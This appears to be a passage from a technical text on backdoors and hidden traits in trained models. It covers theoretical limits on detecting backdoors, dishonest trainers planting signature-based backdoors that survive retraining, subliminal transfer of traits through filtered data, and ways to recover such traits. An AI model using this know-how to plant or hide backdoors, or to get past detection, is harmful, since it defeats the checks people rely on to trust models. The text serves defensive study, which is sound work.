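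A defender can instead check each input while the model runs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. The attacker chooses a function that outputs yes or no, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

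One defence is to learn several replacement functions, each from a fresh, small random sample of the suspect function's answers, and take a vote among them on the suspect input. The defender rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect function's answer. With ε at one in 10,000, a sample of about 2,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing no altered ones. The replacements' accuracy depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the permitted functions can give every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is 20, a replacement learned from clean answers is wrong at most 1% of the time and the defender wins at least about 97% of games, but if it is 2,000, the guarantee is useless.

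Christiano and colleagues prove that no defence can be reliable unless ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. Large networks have a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee would apply to them only if the attacker changed almost nothing. This defence can also take far too much computation. For general programs of reasonable size, they show that no efficient defence exists, again under cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the program to hide the change. Their positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random, since an attacker who could choose it could easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

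Inspecting the data does not reveal how a dishonest trainer trained the model. The surest remedy is for the customer to train the model instead. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the customer supplied. Retraining the finished model a little is less dependable because, as they show, the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

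### Traits carried by unrelated data

A dataset can also change a model's behaviour without containing a trigger or a wrong answer. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a language model that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. This model is the teacher.
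2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without mentioning wolves.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one version of this experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 paper on the same effect, notes that a human reader or a language model acting as judge finds little or no trace of the trait in such data.

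The teachers in these experiments are models, and the usual explanation gives no reason to expect the same effect from human teachers. The effect still matters for human data because some contractors paste in a chatbot's answers. It also occurs with ordinary text, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained students on a biased teacher's paraphrases of such text. The students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, although strict filtering had kept only faithful paraphrases. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it.

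*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, another 2026 paper, explains the geometry. Let θ₀ be the original model's parameters and θ₀ + tΔ the biased teacher's, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and t is the size of the change. If training on the numbers moves the student by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2t(δ · Δ)

Suppose there are two parameters, with t = 1 and Δ = (1, 0), and the student moves by (0.1, 0.2). Its squared distance to the teacher changes by 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the student is now closer to the teacher even though it moved mostly in another direction.

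This works only if δ · Δ is positive, and a shared starting point makes that likely. For a small t, the teacher's outputs on a number prompt differ from the student's by about tJΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. Under squared loss, one training step moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the overlap could have either sign.

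Cloud and colleagues accordingly found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more thoroughly, using many training settings and small models, mostly of 160 million parameters. The table gives their results for number sequences in the Pythia model family, and one comparison with another family. A run counts as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did.

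| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

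The effect is much stronger when the models are closely related, but it can occur when they aren't, so choosing an unrelated student reduces the risk without eliminating it. Some of the largest transfers between different Pythia models came only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

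Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and not with full fine-tuning. It was also sensitive to the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Without the prompt used in training, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning, but on a much smaller model that had not been trained as an assistant. These results could both be right, and the effect would then be real but easily disrupted.

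The frequencies of the numbers sometimes contain a trace of the teacher's trait. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. The resulting lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A defender with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could look for a shift in these frequencies, but the shift wouldn't reveal the trait.

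In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to recover an unknown trait. Their method requires several datasets from the same teacher, each on a different task. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on each dataset and compares the resulting parameter changes. The trait should appear in every change to about the same degree, while skills should vary from task to task.

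Suppose four datasets move the model along the trait's direction by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and along a coding skill's direction by 1, 1, 9 and 9. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the averaged direction is mostly the skill's. Dividing each average by the variance of the changes (0.01 for the trait and 16 for the skill) gives 100 and about 0.3, so the resulting direction is almost entirely the trait's. The engineer then amplifies that direction in the model and reads the model's output. In tests with animal preferences, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

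Egan and colleagues present the method as screening rather than certification, because it always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait. It would also miss a trait that the tasks require. The method can be used only if someone knows that the datasets share a teacher.

An engineer who already knows the trait can more easily reduce its transfer. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far training could move a student along a known trait's direction. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% and slightly lowered accuracy on the main task.

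### Mistake or intention

Knowing exactly what a teacher does would not be enough to determine what the teacher wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes the person's skill and biases. An operator who always releases the cup over the table, just short of the shelf, may be trying to reach the shelf and misjudging the distance, or may want the cup to fall there.

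| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Put the cup on the shelf | Misjudges the distance |
| Drop the cup on the table | Works competently |
| Keep the cup off the table | Does the opposite of what the goal requires |
| None | Repeats a habit |

All four rows predict the same recordings, so more recordings won't show which one is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour when given that goal. The proof is almost trivial, since one such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the goal is.

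Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. "The operator wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly" is about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation of nearly the same complexity as the original. A realistic account of human goals and biases is more complicated than these. They call this part of the argument semi-formal because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

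Reward modeling avoids the difficulty by assuming a planner, a model of how people's preferences lead to their choices. The planner assumed by the Bradley–Terry formula makes only random errors, so the reward model learns a systematic mistake as a preference.

Finding errors requires some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that assumption has to come from outside the recordings. People largely agree about when somebody else has made a mistake, which suggests that they share such assumptions. For a robot task, the written instruction supplies much of this assumption. If the instruction is to put the cup on the shelf, releasing it over the table is an error whatever the operator intended, and the engineer can delete the recording without knowing why it happened.

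The reason for incorrect placements matters more when the engineer has to decide whether to trust the operator's other recordings. A collector could offer a bonus for correct placements. If the operator then succeeds every time, the earlier errors were probably not due to lack of skill, but they could still have come from carelessness or sabotage.
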